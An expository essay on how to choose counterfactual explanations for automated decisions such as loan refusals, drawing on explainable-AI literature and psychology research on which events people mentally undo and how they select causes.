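# Choosing counterfactual explanations for AI decisions in light of human mutability biases

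## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why must someone choose one?

A counterfactual explanation states that a decision would have been different if a specified input or event had been different. For instance, a bank might tell a customer whose loan application failed that it would have approved the loan if they had asked for $2,000 less. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine learning systems intelligible to people, began using these explanations in the late 2010s. The approach spread quickly, and the psychologist Ruth Byrne reports in *Imaginative Thought* (2026) that there are now several hundred algorithms for generating them.

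Much of this work goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a paper about automated decisions under European data protection law. A modern model may contain millions of interacting internal variables, and a lender has little hope of explaining them usefully to a layperson. A counterfactual explanation avoids this problem by describing only how the output depends on facts about the applicant. Wachter and colleagues define it as a statement that the system returned a certain score because certain variables had certain values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed constant. If f is the system and x is the applicant's data, a counterfactual explanation names altered data x′ for which f(x′) is the decision the applicant wanted.

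A counterfactual explanation describes the system, so it can be true even when the system is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman more because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would trust her less" correctly describes his belief, although star signs have nothing to do with honesty. A true counterfactual explanation can likewise reveal that a system follows a foolish or unfair rule.

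### One loan, five true explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a simple formula, counting money in thousands:

score = 2 × income − debt − 3 × amount asked + months since the last missed payment − 6 if the applicant lives in a listed postcode

The bank approves any application that scores 18 or more. One applicant has an income of 30 and debts of 10, asks for 12, last missed a payment four months ago and lives in a listed postcode. The score is 60 − 10 − 36 + 4 − 6 = 12, so the bank refuses. The applicant is six points short, and each of the following changes would have supplied exactly six points with everything else held constant:

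- an income of 33: 66 − 10 − 36 + 4 − 6 = 18
- a debt of 4: 60 − 4 − 36 + 4 − 6 = 18
- a request for 10: 60 − 10 − 30 + 4 − 6 = 18
- a last missed payment ten months ago: 60 − 10 − 36 + 10 − 6 = 18
- a home in an unlisted postcode: 60 − 10 − 36 + 4 = 18

So this one refusal has five true counterfactual explanations, counting only those that change a single input. Changing two inputs can also work: an income of 32 with a debt of 8 reaches 18, as do countless other combinations. Each of the five single changes is sufficient to reverse the decision, but none is necessary, because any of the other four would also reverse it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) draws a general distinction between necessary and sufficient reasons, and classes nearly all existing explanation methods as producing sufficient ones.

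### "Because" and "even if"

*Counterfactuals in Minds and Machines*, a 2025 tutorial by Tsirtsis, Gerstenberg and Gomez-Rodriguez, compares causal and counterfactual explanations using the example of a person who is late for work. The causal explanation is "because I missed the bus", and the counterfactual one is "had I not missed the bus, I would have been on time". The counterfactual adds a situation that did not happen and invites a comparison with what did. The two forms are often used together. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant is told that the bank denied the loan because their income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have secured it.

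Causal and counterfactual explanations can still differ. An early expert system might justify a tax cut by citing two preconditions, high inflation and a trade deficit. Wachter and colleagues point out that this single explanation yields two counterfactuals, since the system would not have recommended the cut if inflation had been lower or if there had been no deficit. A causal explanation can list conditions together, but a counterfactual has to specify which of them to change. People also focus on different events in the two kinds of explanation. Byrne reports that when people are asked about a crash in which a drunk driver hit a motorist who had taken an unusual route home, they tend to name the drunk driver as the cause but to imagine the motorist taking the usual route.

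A "because" explanation need not mention any alternative. *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning* (2020) includes a loan system that justifies a refusal only by precedent, saying that the bank also turned down an earlier customer who had the same profile and asked for the same amount. This may be accurate, but it gives the applicant almost nothing to act on.

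A semi-factual is an "even if" statement, which says that the outcome would have been the same despite some change. Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, describe a customer who is refused a $70,000 loan and learns that the bank would have refused even $10,000. This is discouraging but informative, because it suggests that the size of the loan was not the main obstacle and prompts the customer to look for another, such as a poor credit rating. Aryal and Keane treat the semi-factual as a special case of the counterfactual, since it too departs from the facts. To build a counterfactual, designers usually look for the smallest change that alters the outcome, whereas for a semi-factual they often look for the largest change that doesn't. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, find no universally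 accepted formal definition of a semi-factual.

The loan case shows why the difference matters to the applicant. With half the debt paid off, the applicant would have scored 17, so the bank could truthfully offer the semi-factual, "Even if you had cleared half your debt, we would still have refused." An applicant who heard this would probably conclude that debt didn't matter, which is close to false, because repaying one thousand more would have brought approval. Aryal and Keane note that semi-factuals are often used to persuade people that a feature matters less than it first seemed.

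### Three purposes

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for an explanation, all from the point of view of the person whom the decision affects.

The person should be able to understand why the system reached the decision. A counterfactual helps by showing that the outcome depended on a particular input, though how much understanding this provides is disputed. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (2020), Verma, Dickerson and Hines describe Alice, who is refused a mortgage and wants to know why the bank refused and what she can do differently. "Your credit score was too low" answers her first question. Advice to raise her income by $10,000 or take a master's degree answers the second, and in their view counterfactual explanations do not explicitly address the "why". That seems a little too strong, since learning that 3,000 more in income would have reversed a refusal tells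 an applicant something about the reasons for it. But the answer is only partial, as Wachter and colleagues accept. They warn that if a counterfactual leaves an attribute such as race unchanged, we cannot infer that the attribute was irrelevant. Our applicant, told only about income, would learn nothing about the postcode rule.

An explanation should also give the person grounds to contest the decision. An organisation may hold tens of thousands of items of data about a person, who has to check them all if they don't know which ones counted. An applicant who knows that low income decided the matter need only check whether the income record is wrong or incomplete. European law has moved some way towards this idea. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union said that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result. Any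 of the five loan explanations would seem to fit that description.

Finally, the person should learn what to change to get a better decision next time. Engineers call such advice algorithmic recourse. This aim is harder to meet than the other two, because a statement about a past decision now has to hold in the future. The bank may have replaced its model by then. The explanation also describes a case in which "all the rest had stayed constant", and a person planning ahead can't count on that. Suppose the applicant waits six months, so that the missed payment is ten months old, but interest meanwhile adds 1 to the debt. The new score is 17 and the bank refuses again, even though the original explanation was true. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could partly solve this problem by contractually promising approval to anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period.

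The five loan explanations are equally true, but they serve these purposes very differently, and they also point the finger at different people.

| If only… | Possible remedy | Possible complaint | Who looks at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| income had been 33 | find better-paid work | the bank left overtime out of the income figure | an employer who pays badly |
| debt had been 4 | repay 6 | the file still shows a loan that the applicant has cleared | the applicant, for borrowing |
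| the request had been for 10 | apply again for less | a broker advised asking for 12 | the broker |
| the last missed payment had been ten months ago | wait six months | the payment did go through, and the record is wrong | whoever was supposed to pay that bill |
| the home had been in another postcode | move house | the rule itself is unfair | the bank, for scoring people by postcode |

An applicant given the explanation about the request will probably apply again for 10 and think no more about it, but one given the explanation about the postcode may well call a lawyer.

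### Why not give all of them?

The bank could avoid choosing by giving the applicant every true counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several diverse ones, though not all. They worry that a single counterfactual may rest on a fact that is correct and that the person cannot change, even though some other change would have been easy. For example, a tenant who cannot afford to move might hear only about the postcode, when a request for 2 thousand less would have succeeded.

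Offering a list helps, but someone still has to decide which counterfactuals to include and which to put first. Once combinations of changes count, even a formula with five inputs has more true counterfactuals than anyone could read, and real systems may use hundreds of inputs. The lender also has a reason to keep the list short. Suppose an applicant knew that the formula was a weighted sum, and learned that 3 more in income, 6 less in debt, 2 less in the request or 6 more months would each be just enough for approval. The applicant could then work out that the bank weights those inputs in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3 : 1. Wachter and colleagues argue that counterfactual explanations can protect trade secrets, provided there are reasonable limits on how many an organisation must give.

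The usual practice is to present the "closest" counterfactual, the one that departs least from the facts, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* notes that most research has considered no other type. Someone must still choose how to measure closeness, and in doing so they choose the explanation, perhaps without noticing. In the loan case, the smallest change to money, measured in thousands, is to lower the request by 2. Measured in percentages, it is to raise income by a tenth, because the request would have to fall by a sixth.

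That person usually acts for the organisation that made the decision. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) examines explanations that single out a few inputs. These include counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that American credit law has long required lenders to state. The paper warns of the "unchecked power" such explanations give to decision makers. In the loan case, for example, a bank that preferred not to discuss its postcode list could send every refused applicant in those postcodes a true statement about the size of the loan requested, and no applicant could tell from the letter that other explanations existed.

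### Mutability, and a word with two meanings

People who read these explanations have their own preferences about what to change. In psychology, an event's mutability is how readily people imagine it having gone differently, which Byrne ties to how easily an alternative comes to mind. Experiments suggest that people more readily imagine changes to exceptional events, actions, recent events and events within someone's control than to others.

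Engineers use "mutable" differently from psychologists. Verma and colleagues call a feature mutable if its value can change during a person's life, as income can and country of origin cannot. "Actionable feature" is a safer term for an input that the affected person could change, which is what matters in giving advice. Features that are highly mutable in the psychologists' sense are often not actionable. For example, it is easy to imagine that a payment missed four months ago was made on time, but the applicant can no longer change that and can only wait.

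If our applicant thought "if only" about the refusal on their own, they would probably focus on the amount, because asking for 12 was a recent action under their control. The postcode is a standing condition of the applicant's life and has none of these features, so the same habits of thought would tend to leave the bank's most questionable rule unexamined.

The designer of an explanation must therefore decide how to treat these habits. One option is to follow them, on the grounds that people will find such explanations natural and easy to use. Byrne (2019) leans this way in *Counterfactuals in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and regards findings about the counterfactuals people create as a helpful guide for AI. Another option is to correct the habits by presenting alternatives that people tend to overlook. A third is to choose according to what the explanation is for, so an applicant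 who needs the money this month and one who suspects discrimination should get different explanations of the same score.

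## Which events do people change when they imagine "if only"?

Psychologists usually study "if only" thoughts by giving people a short story with a bad ending and asking how it could have ended differently. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) suggested that people answer by running a rough mental simulation. If the simulation easily produces a different ending, people feel that this ending nearly happened.

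In one of Kahneman and Tversky's stories, Mr Crane and Mr Tees share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic, and arrive thirty minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr Crane hears that his flight left on time, and Mr Tees hears that his left five minutes ago. Asked who was more upset, 96% of students chose Mr Tees. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, but Mr Tees needs to imagine saving only five minutes to catch his. Kahneman and Tversky found this curious, because anyone who can imagine a unicorn should also be able to imagine a road without traffic. They concluded that something limits which alternatives come to mind, and looked for the rules that govern it.

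### Exceptional events

Their main experiment used a story about a car crash. Mr Jones, a 47-year-old banker, is driving home from work. At a junction he brakes hard for an amber light, as he often does, although he could easily have driven through. When the light changes he sets off, and a truck driven by a teenage boy on drugs hits his car and kills him.

Two groups of just over sixty students read different versions. In one, Mr Jones left work at his regular time but took an unusual route along the shore to enjoy the view. In the other, he took his regular route but left early to do some chores. The students then completed the sentence "If only…" as his family and friends might have done. Their first answers fell into these groups:

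| What the student changed | Unusual route | Unusual time |
|---|---|---|
| the route | 33 | 8 |
| the time he left work | 2 | 16 |
| stopping at the amber light | 14 | 19 |
| the boy being there | 13 | 18 |
| something else | 3 | 1 |

About half the students changed the route when it was unusual, compared with roughly one in eight when it was not. Similarly, 16 students changed the departure time when it was unusually early, compared with 2 when it was normal. This tendency to change unusual events is called the exceptionality effect. It is only a tendency, because even when the departure was unusually early, more students changed the amber light or the boy than the departure time.

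No student wrote that Mr Jones would have survived if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier. The meeting of the two vehicles at that instant was the least likely event in the story, so people evidently do not just remove the most improbable event. Kahneman and Tversky also inferred that people do not undo events by changing a quantity from one arbitrary value to another. Many counterfactual explanations of AI decisions make this kind of change, such as "If your income had been 33 instead of 30". Few loan applicants would probably have thought of that unprompted.

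Kahneman and Tversky described the pattern with an image from cross-country skiing. A "downhill" change removes something surprising from the story, an "uphill" change adds something surprising, and a "horizontal" change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is equally likely. In their data, downhill changes were common, uphill ones fairly rare and horizontal ones absent. The image implies that distance in the imagination, unlike distance on a map, depends on direction. It is shorter from the unusual route to the usual one than the other way round. The amber light fits this pattern less well. Mr Jones habitually stopped, so the quarter or so of students who wished that he had driven through were imagining a departure from his routine.

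Kahneman and Dale Miller developed the idea into norm theory in 1986. According to this theory, after an event happens, people work out what would have been normal by thinking of things to compare it with. An unusual event readily brings its usual counterpart to mind, but not the reverse. Kahneman and Miller also proposed that the more easily people can think of a better alternative, the more strongly they react to what happened. They illustrated this with two drivers who each pick up a hitchhiker and get robbed. Mr Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers, while Mr Smith often does. Of 138 people, 88% expected Mr Jones to feel more regret.

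**Improving the outcome can matter more than restoring what was normal.** In the crash story, the usual route was also the safe one, so we can't tell whether students wanted to restore what was normal or to save Mr Jones. Dixon and Byrne (2011), in *"If only" counterfactual thoughts about exceptional actions*, separated the two with a card game. Peter usually bets €10, but this time he bets €20 and loses. Of his three opponents, one matches only small bets, another matches small or medium bets, and the third matches any bet, so a bigger bet drives opponents out of the game. Students completed the sentence "things could have been different if…" after learning who held the best cards. The table gives the results for the groups (30 students each) that had not first explained which bet they thought best.

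| What students learned about the cards | Result of a €10 bet (usual) | Result of a €30 bet (unusual) | Chose €10 | Chose €30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opponent who matches any bet had the best cards | smaller loss | bigger loss | 43% | 10% |
| The opponent who matches medium bets had the best cards | smaller loss | bigger loss or a win | 50% | 40% |
| As in the row above, and Peter's cards beat those of the opponent who matches any bet | smaller loss | a win | 10% | 67% |

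In the first row, students restored Peter's usual bet. In the second, they had no clear preference, and in the third, they strongly preferred the other unusual bet, because it would have driven out the one opponent who could beat him. Few students had thought a €30 bet wise before they knew the result. Dixon and Byrne conclude that people care more about how good the alternative outcome is than about how normal or sensible the alternative action is.

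In all three versions, the students who changed a bet changed the same event, Peter's unusual €20 bet, but they differed over what to replace it with. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the idea that people always change unusual events back to normal ones, and weaker evidence against the idea that unusual events attract their attention. People often describe the result as a reversal of the exceptionality effect, but that description fits the first idea better than the second.

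People can also focus less on an event when there was a good reason for it. Dixon and Byrne cite research in which readers no longer focused on Mr Jones's scenic route when he took it to collect medicine for his sick wife. When an outcome is unusual, people mostly change the unusual events that led to it, but when it is ordinary they change usual and unusual events alike. The exceptionality effect may therefore be weak when a bank refuses most applicants, because a refusal is then an ordinary outcome.

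**The effect replicates, but its size depends on how researchers ask.** In *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, Kutscher and Feldman (2018) repeated three classic experiments, preregistering their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Of 342 American participants, 92% expected more regret from the driver who rarely took hitchhikers, close to the original 88%. In a similar comparison of two car accidents, 81% thought the driver on the unusual route would be more upset, compared with 82% in the original.

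Kutscher and Feldman had less success replicating the third experiment, which described a man who loses the use of an arm after walking in on a robbery, either at his regular shop or at one he seldom visits. Miller and Cathy McFarland reported in 1986 that people awarded the man more compensation if he seldom visited the shop. Kutscher and Feldman found no such difference, either in their first sample or in a second one of 342 people, but participants in both samples did expect him to feel more regret if he seldom visited the shop.

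The first two effects were probably so large because participants saw both drivers side by side, and the men differed only in that one had broken a habit. In the robbery experiment, each participant read about only one man, which is closer to ordinary life.

*Impact of past behavior normality* (Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman, 2020), a preregistered meta-analysis of 48 studies with 4,212 participants, confirms how much this matters. In the 13 studies with side-by-side comparisons, the effect was a Hedges' g of 1.98, meaning that the two averages differed by 1.98 standard deviations. In the 35 experiments that gave each group a single version, g was 0.60, and for measures of counterfactual thought it was 0.39. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 1.98 means that a random person judging the exceptional case will score higher than a random person judging the routine one about 92% of the time.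 At 0.39 this falls to 61%, where 50% would mean no effect.

The figure of 0.39 is the most relevant for choosing explanations, but it is a rough guide. Some of the studies behind it counted how many alternatives people listed, and others asked how strongly people agreed that things "should have been" different. Neither measure directly shows which event a person would change first. The exceptionality effect looks real and fairly general, but the evidence is better for regret than for the choice of what to undo. The effect also seems too weak to predict what any one person will think.

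### Actions

The standard example of the action effect, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1982, involves two shareholders. Mr Paul owns shares in company A. He considers switching to company B, decides against it, and later finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had switched. Mr George owned shares in company B but switched to company A, and finds that he would have been $1,200 better off if he had kept his original shares. Both men now own shares in company A and have missed out on the same sum, but 92% of people asked thought Mr George would feel more regret.

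Norm theory treats this as another case of exceptionality. Doing something is a departure from how things were, so the obvious alternative to Mr George's switch is that he left his shares alone. To undo Mr Paul's loss, people have to imagine an action that never took place. Dixon and Byrne note that people also change actions more than inactions when they think about good outcomes.

The 92% again comes from a side-by-side comparison. Kutscher and Feldman point to 1997 experiments by N'gbala and Branscombe, who presented the fates of an active and a passive person both together and separately. Participants who read about both people expected the active one to feel much more regret, but the effect was very weak when each participant read about only one. This is a reason for caution in applying the action effect to explanations, since a person who receives a decision from a bank or a welfare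 office normally sees only their own case.

The effect also depends on what people regard as normal. Fillon and colleagues cite research in which changing the norm reversed it, so that inaction led to greater regret. In a well-known example from 2002, Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues described football coaches whose teams had just lost. If the team lost again, readers expected more regret from a coach who had left the line-up unchanged than from one who had changed it. After one defeat people expect a coach to do something, so doing nothing becomes the exception. Similarly, the meta-analysis found a stronger exceptionality effect when a person's routine was to act than when it was to do nothing, which suggests that an unusual failure to act can be very noticeable. A borrower who has paid on time for years and then forgets one payment seems to be an example of this.

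**Over a lifetime, people regret what they did not do.** Gilovich and Medvec argued in 1995 that the action effect reverses with time. They asked people about two students at the same university who both considered transferring. One transferred, the other stayed, and both came to regret their decisions. About three-quarters of respondents thought the student who transferred would feel more regret at first, but nearly two-thirds thought the one who stayed would feel more in the long run. When people looked back over their own lives, they also tended to regret things they had failed to do, such as finish their education.

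Gilovich and Medvec offered several reasons why people come to regret failures to act more than actions. People often take steps to repair a bad action, or find some good in it. The fears that once held them back fade, so an old failure to act becomes hard to justify. And the consequences of an action are finite, whereas someone who never went to university can keep imagining new benefits of having gone.

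Byrne and McEleney (2000) found a limit to this reversal. They asked about investors like Mr Paul and Mr George in the long term as well as the short term, and people still focused on the investor who had acted. These stories give the exact result of the other choice, so people can't imagine it as larger than it was. The long-term reversal seems to depend on not knowing how things would have turned out.

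Attempts to replicate the reversal have had mixed results. According to FORRT's database entry *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, Yeung and Feldman's 2022 replication used the designs of four original studies and found support for the pattern with three of them, though with weaker effects. Richardson and Gilovich (2023) also revisit the pattern, which Gilovich helped propose, in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*.

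The long-term reversal probably matters little for most automated decisions, because people read a refusal within days and a counterfactual explanation tells them what would have happened otherwise. Both conditions favour a focus on actions. But the action effect seems to be the least reliable of the four when someone sees only a single case, and it can reverse when people expected action.

### Recent events

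Miller and Gunasegaram (1990) devised a story in which Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each man wins £1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses a head first, then Cooper tosses a tail, so neither wins anything. Byrne, Culhane and Tasso (1995) report in *The Temporality Effect in Thinking about What Might Have Been* that more than 80% of their participants found it easier to imagine Cooper tossing a head than Jones tossing a tail. Participants also expected Cooper to feel guiltier. These judgments are illogical, because both tosses were chance and a different result from either man would have won the money.

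People may change the last event because it is the freshest in memory. Byrne, Culhane and Tasso proposed instead that people take the first event as given and interpret later events against it. They tested this with a card game in which two players win if they pick the same colour. Jones picks a black card, and then a technical hitch stops the game for a few minutes. In one version, Jones picks black again after the restart and Brady then picks red. In the other, Jones picks red after the restart and Brady then picks black. The players lose in both versions, and Brady always picks last.

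When Jones repeated his first colour, 59% of students changed Brady's card and 23% changed Jones's. When Jones had switched colours, the figures were 44% and 42%, so the temporal order effect disappeared. His abandoned black card had given students a ready-made alternative to his red one. Freshness can't explain this difference, because it should lead people to blame the loss on Brady's card in both versions. The experiment had only 75 participants and the key difference barely reached statistical significance, but a second experiment with 94 students found the same pattern when the players won.

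In *The temporality effect in counterfactual thinking about what might have been*, Byrne, Segura and colleagues (2000) extended the work to five experiments and again eliminated the effect with a restarted game. They also changed the order in which the story mentions the two picks. People still undid the pick that happened second, even when they read about it first, so a designer could not cancel the effect just by listing events in a different order.

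Changing the description of the rules can have a larger effect. Students read about two players who both picked black and lost a game that they would have won with two different colours. When students read that the players would win if one of them, but not both, picked a red card, 40% changed only the first pick and 24% only the second. When the rule mentioned a black card instead, 25% changed only the first and 38% only the second, although this second difference was marginal. The facts and the winning combinations were the same both times. The rule that mentioned red seems to have supplied an alternative to the first player's black card, just as the restarted game did.

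**Odds and choices also affect which events people change.** Barbara Spellman proposed in 1997 that people credit each event according to how much it changes the probability of the outcome. Before anyone tosses a coin, Jones and Cooper have a 1/2 chance of winning. The chance is still 1/2 after Jones tosses a head, but it falls to 0 when Cooper tosses a tail. Only the second toss changes the chance of winning, so people who follow the probabilities will undo that toss.

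Uneven odds can separate the effect of probability from that of order. Killingberg (2023), a bachelor's thesis at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, includes an experiment with 327 participants in which players draw marbles from a sack of 30 red and 70 blue and need matching colours. If the draws are independent, the chance of a match at the start is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. If the first player draws red, the chance falls to 0.30, and a blue marble from the second player then reduces it to 0. The two draws lower the chance by similar amounts, 0.28 and 0.30. But if the first player draws blue, the chance rises to 0.70, and a red marble from the second player then reduces it to 0. On Spellman's account, people should focus on the second draw much more when the first marble is blue. Killingberg found that the odds affected the tendency to undo the later event.

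But probability can't fully explain the effect. In the restarted card game, the effect disappeared when Jones switched colours, even though switching didn't change the odds.

The temporal order effect has held up well in replications. Killingberg also ran two preregistered replications, with 211 participants for the coin toss and 664 for a 2002 study by Segura, Fernandez-Berrocal and Byrne, and found the effect in both. Nordbø (2023), in *Revisiting Temporality Effect*, also replicated the coin toss result and the finding that people undo the later event after a win. An extension that gave the players a choice removed the effect and even reversed it. A third thesis from the same university, *The temporality-effect in counterfactual thinking*, reports two more successful replications. These are student projects, and Killingberg and Nordbø had the same supervisor, so results from elsewhere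 would be useful.

The size of the effect is less clear. The 80% in the original study came from asking people which of two changes came to mind more readily. When students completed a sentence in their own words, 59% changed the later event, and a fair number changed the earlier one or both.

The effect is also limited to events that do not cause one another. In 1987 Wells, Taylor and Turtle wrote a story about a man who hurries to a sale and arrives too late, after a speeding ticket, a flat tyre, a traffic jam and a group of slow pedestrians. Each delay makes him just late enough to run into the next. The researchers shuffled the order, and people tended to undo whichever event came first. Segura and colleagues likewise found in 2002 that people tended to undo the first cause in a causal chain and the last event in an independent sequence. This matters for credit decisions because one financial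 problem often causes another. If a lost job led to a missed payment and the missed payment to a lower credit rating, we should expect people to undo the lost job, even though the rating changed most recently.

### Controllable events

In a story that Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo used in 1991, a man gets home too late to save his dying wife. Several things delayed him on the way, including a fallen tree in the road and a stop at a bar for a drink. People mostly wished that he had not stopped for the drink. Dixon and Byrne note that people did this even when the stop was part of his routine. A controllable event can therefore attract "if only" thoughts without being exceptional, which we would not expect from the simplest form of norm theory.

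Kutscher and Feldman's robbery experiments provide a preregistered test of control, though they measured regret and not the event that people would change. Some participants read that the victim went to the unfamiliar shop because he wanted a change, and others that his regular shop had closed for renovations. They rated his regret from 1 to 5:

| Why he was in that shop | First sample | Second sample |
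|---|---|---|
| It was his regular shop | 3.95 | 3.96 |
| His regular shop had closed | 4.32 | 4.34 |
| He wanted a change | 4.53 | 4.69 |

An exception that circumstances forced on the man still produced more regret than routine did, and an exception he chose produced modestly more again. This additional regret was not statistically significant in the first sample but was clearer in the second. In their meta-analysis, Fillon and colleagues also tested whether control strengthens the exceptionality effect, but the differences they highlight are for the status quo and action, not control. The evidence that control has a separate influence seems reasonable, but we know less about the size of its effect than about the size of the effect of exceptional events.

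**The person involved may think differently from a reader.** Almost all the evidence so far comes from people reading about somebody else, and their answers depend on whose perspective they take. In another version of the car crash, Kahneman and Tversky added that the boy, Tom, had quarrelled with his father, grabbed the car keys from the living-room table and driven off. Some students completed "If only…" as Tom's relatives would, and 68% of them removed him from the scene, most often by imagining the keys somewhere else. Of those who answered as Mr Jones's relatives, only 28% mentioned Tom. Kahneman and Tversky call this the focus rule, meaning that people tend to change some feature of whatever is at the centre of their attention.

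In 2007, Girotto and colleagues compared people who had lived through an event with people who read about it. Each player chose one of two envelopes, each containing a problem, and tried to solve the problem in a limited time to win a prize, but failed. Readers of a story about such a player tended to undo the choice, with thoughts like "if only she had picked the other envelope". Earlier research would predict this, since the choice was an action under the player's control. The players themselves mostly wished that they had had more time, or a pen and paper, which were features of the problem that they had never controlled.

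Girotto and colleagues think that players and readers differ because the two roles make different information available. A player who has just struggled with a problem knows a great deal about what made it hard, whereas a reader knows little except that there was a choice. The team also tested, over eight experiments, whether players were protecting their pride, and concluded that motives did not explain the difference. Later work by Pighin and colleagues (2011) supports this. They reported that people who watched someone attempt the task, and had no pride at stake, also thought about better ways to solve the chosen problem and not about the unchosen one.

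For explanations of AI decisions, this may be the most important limit on the research into all four tendencies. An applicant refused by a bank is in the position of a player, not a reader. They know how long the form took, which documents they couldn't find and what the broker told them, and their first "if only" may well be about one of these. An official reviewing the refusal from a file is much more like Girotto's readers, and seems more likely to imagine changing the applicant's decision to ask for so much money.

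## Are these habits errors or a sensible way to find causes?

An explanation should correct people's habits only if the habits mislead them, and psychologists disagree about how often they do. Some think the habits are a fairly good method of causal selection, which means picking one of several necessary conditions as "the" cause of an outcome. Others point to cases where people mentally undo something they don't regard as the cause, or condemn an action mainly because they can easily imagine it not happening. Both sides have good evidence, partly because they have asked people different questions.

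### Why unusual events often make good causes

Suppose someone drops a lit match in a forest and starts a fire. The fire also needed oxygen, but nobody would say that oxygen caused it. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) attributes this to oxygen normally being present in air. In a place where people struck matches all day and oxygen was only occasionally present, we would probably say that the oxygen caused the fire.

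This looks like a useful habit. Quillien and Lucas (2023) argue in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* that causal selection helps people find causes that generalise, meaning they would have produced the same outcome even if other circumstances had been a little different. Oxygen does not generalise as a cause of fire, because it is nearly everywhere and fires are rare. Someone who learns that dropped matches cause fires will prevent more fires than someone who learns that oxygen does.

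The alternatives people imagine also influence what they regard as a cause. Byrne describes a runner who takes a painkiller for a sore ankle, becomes tired as a side effect and loses her race by milliseconds. People gave the painkiller a bigger causal role if they knew of an alternative drug without side effects, and a smaller role if the alternative had the same side effects. This seems reasonable, because swapping one tiring drug for another wouldn't have won her the race.

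Icard and colleagues expressed the idea as a formula for causal strength. Suppose an outcome happens only if two independent events, C and A, both happen, and this time both did. In their model, a person judges how far C caused the outcome by imagining the situation many times. C happens in a share P(C) of these imagined versions, and the more normal C is, the higher P(C) is.

- When C doesn't happen, the person keeps A as it was and asks whether the outcome would still have occurred. It never would, because it needs both events, so all of these versions count in favour of C as a cause. They make up a share 1 − P(C) of the total.
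- When C does happen, the person lets A vary and asks whether C would have been enough. It is enough only if A happens too, so a fraction P(A) of these versions count in favour of C.

Adding the two parts gives:

strength of C = (1 − P(C)) + P(C) × P(A)

Suppose C is rare, with P(C) = 0.1, and A is common, with P(A) = 0.9. C scores 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and A scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. Both events were equally necessary for the outcome, but the rare one scores about five times as high.

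The ranking flips if either event alone would have been enough to produce the outcome. Versions where C is missing no longer count in favour of C, because A still produces the outcome. The outcome always follows when C is present, so the strength of C is P(C), which is 0.1 for the rare event and 0.9 for the common one.

Nobody had predicted this reversal, so Icard and colleagues tested it. In one story, Billy and Suzy walk into a room and set off a motion detector. Some participants read that Billy was breaking a rule by being there, and others read that he was following one. The detector needed two people to go off in some versions and only one in others. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that Billy caused it to go off. A second experiment replaced rule-breaking with unlikely events. The table gives the average ratings across four stories in each experiment.

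| Experiment | Structure | Abnormal event | Normal event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule (426 people) | outcome needs both events | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Breaking a rule (426 people) | either event is enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event (370 people) | outcome needs both events | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely event (370 people) | either event is enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The reversal appeared both times. This is hard to explain if people call Billy a cause because they want to blame him, since that wish should raise his rating in both versions of the story.

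Loan refusals can have either structure. The applicant in our example was so close to approval that improving any one of the five inputs enough would have reversed the decision. The refusal needed all five, so an unusual input should stand out as the cause. Another applicant might be refused for two separate reasons, each sufficient alone. By the formula, this person should pay less attention to the unusual reason than to the ordinary one.

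The same reasoning may explain the action effect. If doing nothing is normal, an action has a low P(C), so it scores highly as a cause when it was necessary for the outcome. When either an action or an inaction would have been enough, the inaction should score higher. Suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of two switches is on. A guard finds the first switch on and leaves it, then turns on the second. Leaving the first switch on should seem more of a cause than turning on the second, and experiments on cases with this structure have found that pattern.

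Quillien and Lucas propose a rival formula. They agree that people imagine many alternatives, but they think people favour ones that are both likely and close to what happened. In their model, a person imagines each event by keeping what actually happened with probability s and otherwise sampling its value afresh according to the odds. The person then judges an event C to be the cause to the extent that C and the outcome vary together across the imagined versions. In simple cases, this measure is the correlation between C and the outcome.

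The value of s that best fitted their experiments was 0.73. In the worked example, the rare event then happens in 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.1 = 75.7% of the imagined versions, and the common one in 97.3%. The correlation with the outcome is about 0.95 for the rare event and 0.28 for the common one, so the rare event ranks higher under both theories here.

To separate the theories, Quillien and Lucas used a game in which a player draws one ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three coloured balls. Two urns contain 10% coloured balls and the other two contain 90%. The player draws four coloured balls, so would have won without any one of them. Icard and colleagues' formula therefore predicts higher causal ratings for the likely draws, but the 37 participants rated the unlikely ones higher, by 6.45 to 5.35 on a nine-point scale.

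Further games showed that people do not always favour rare events. In one, coloured balls made up 5%, 50% and 95% of three urns, and the player needed two coloured balls to win and drew three. People rated the 50% draw highest as a cause. This makes sense because the 5% urn usually gives a black ball and the 95% urn a coloured one, so the result usually depends on the 50% urn. When the player instead drew a black ball from the 95% urn and still won, people rated the 5% draw above the 50% draw.

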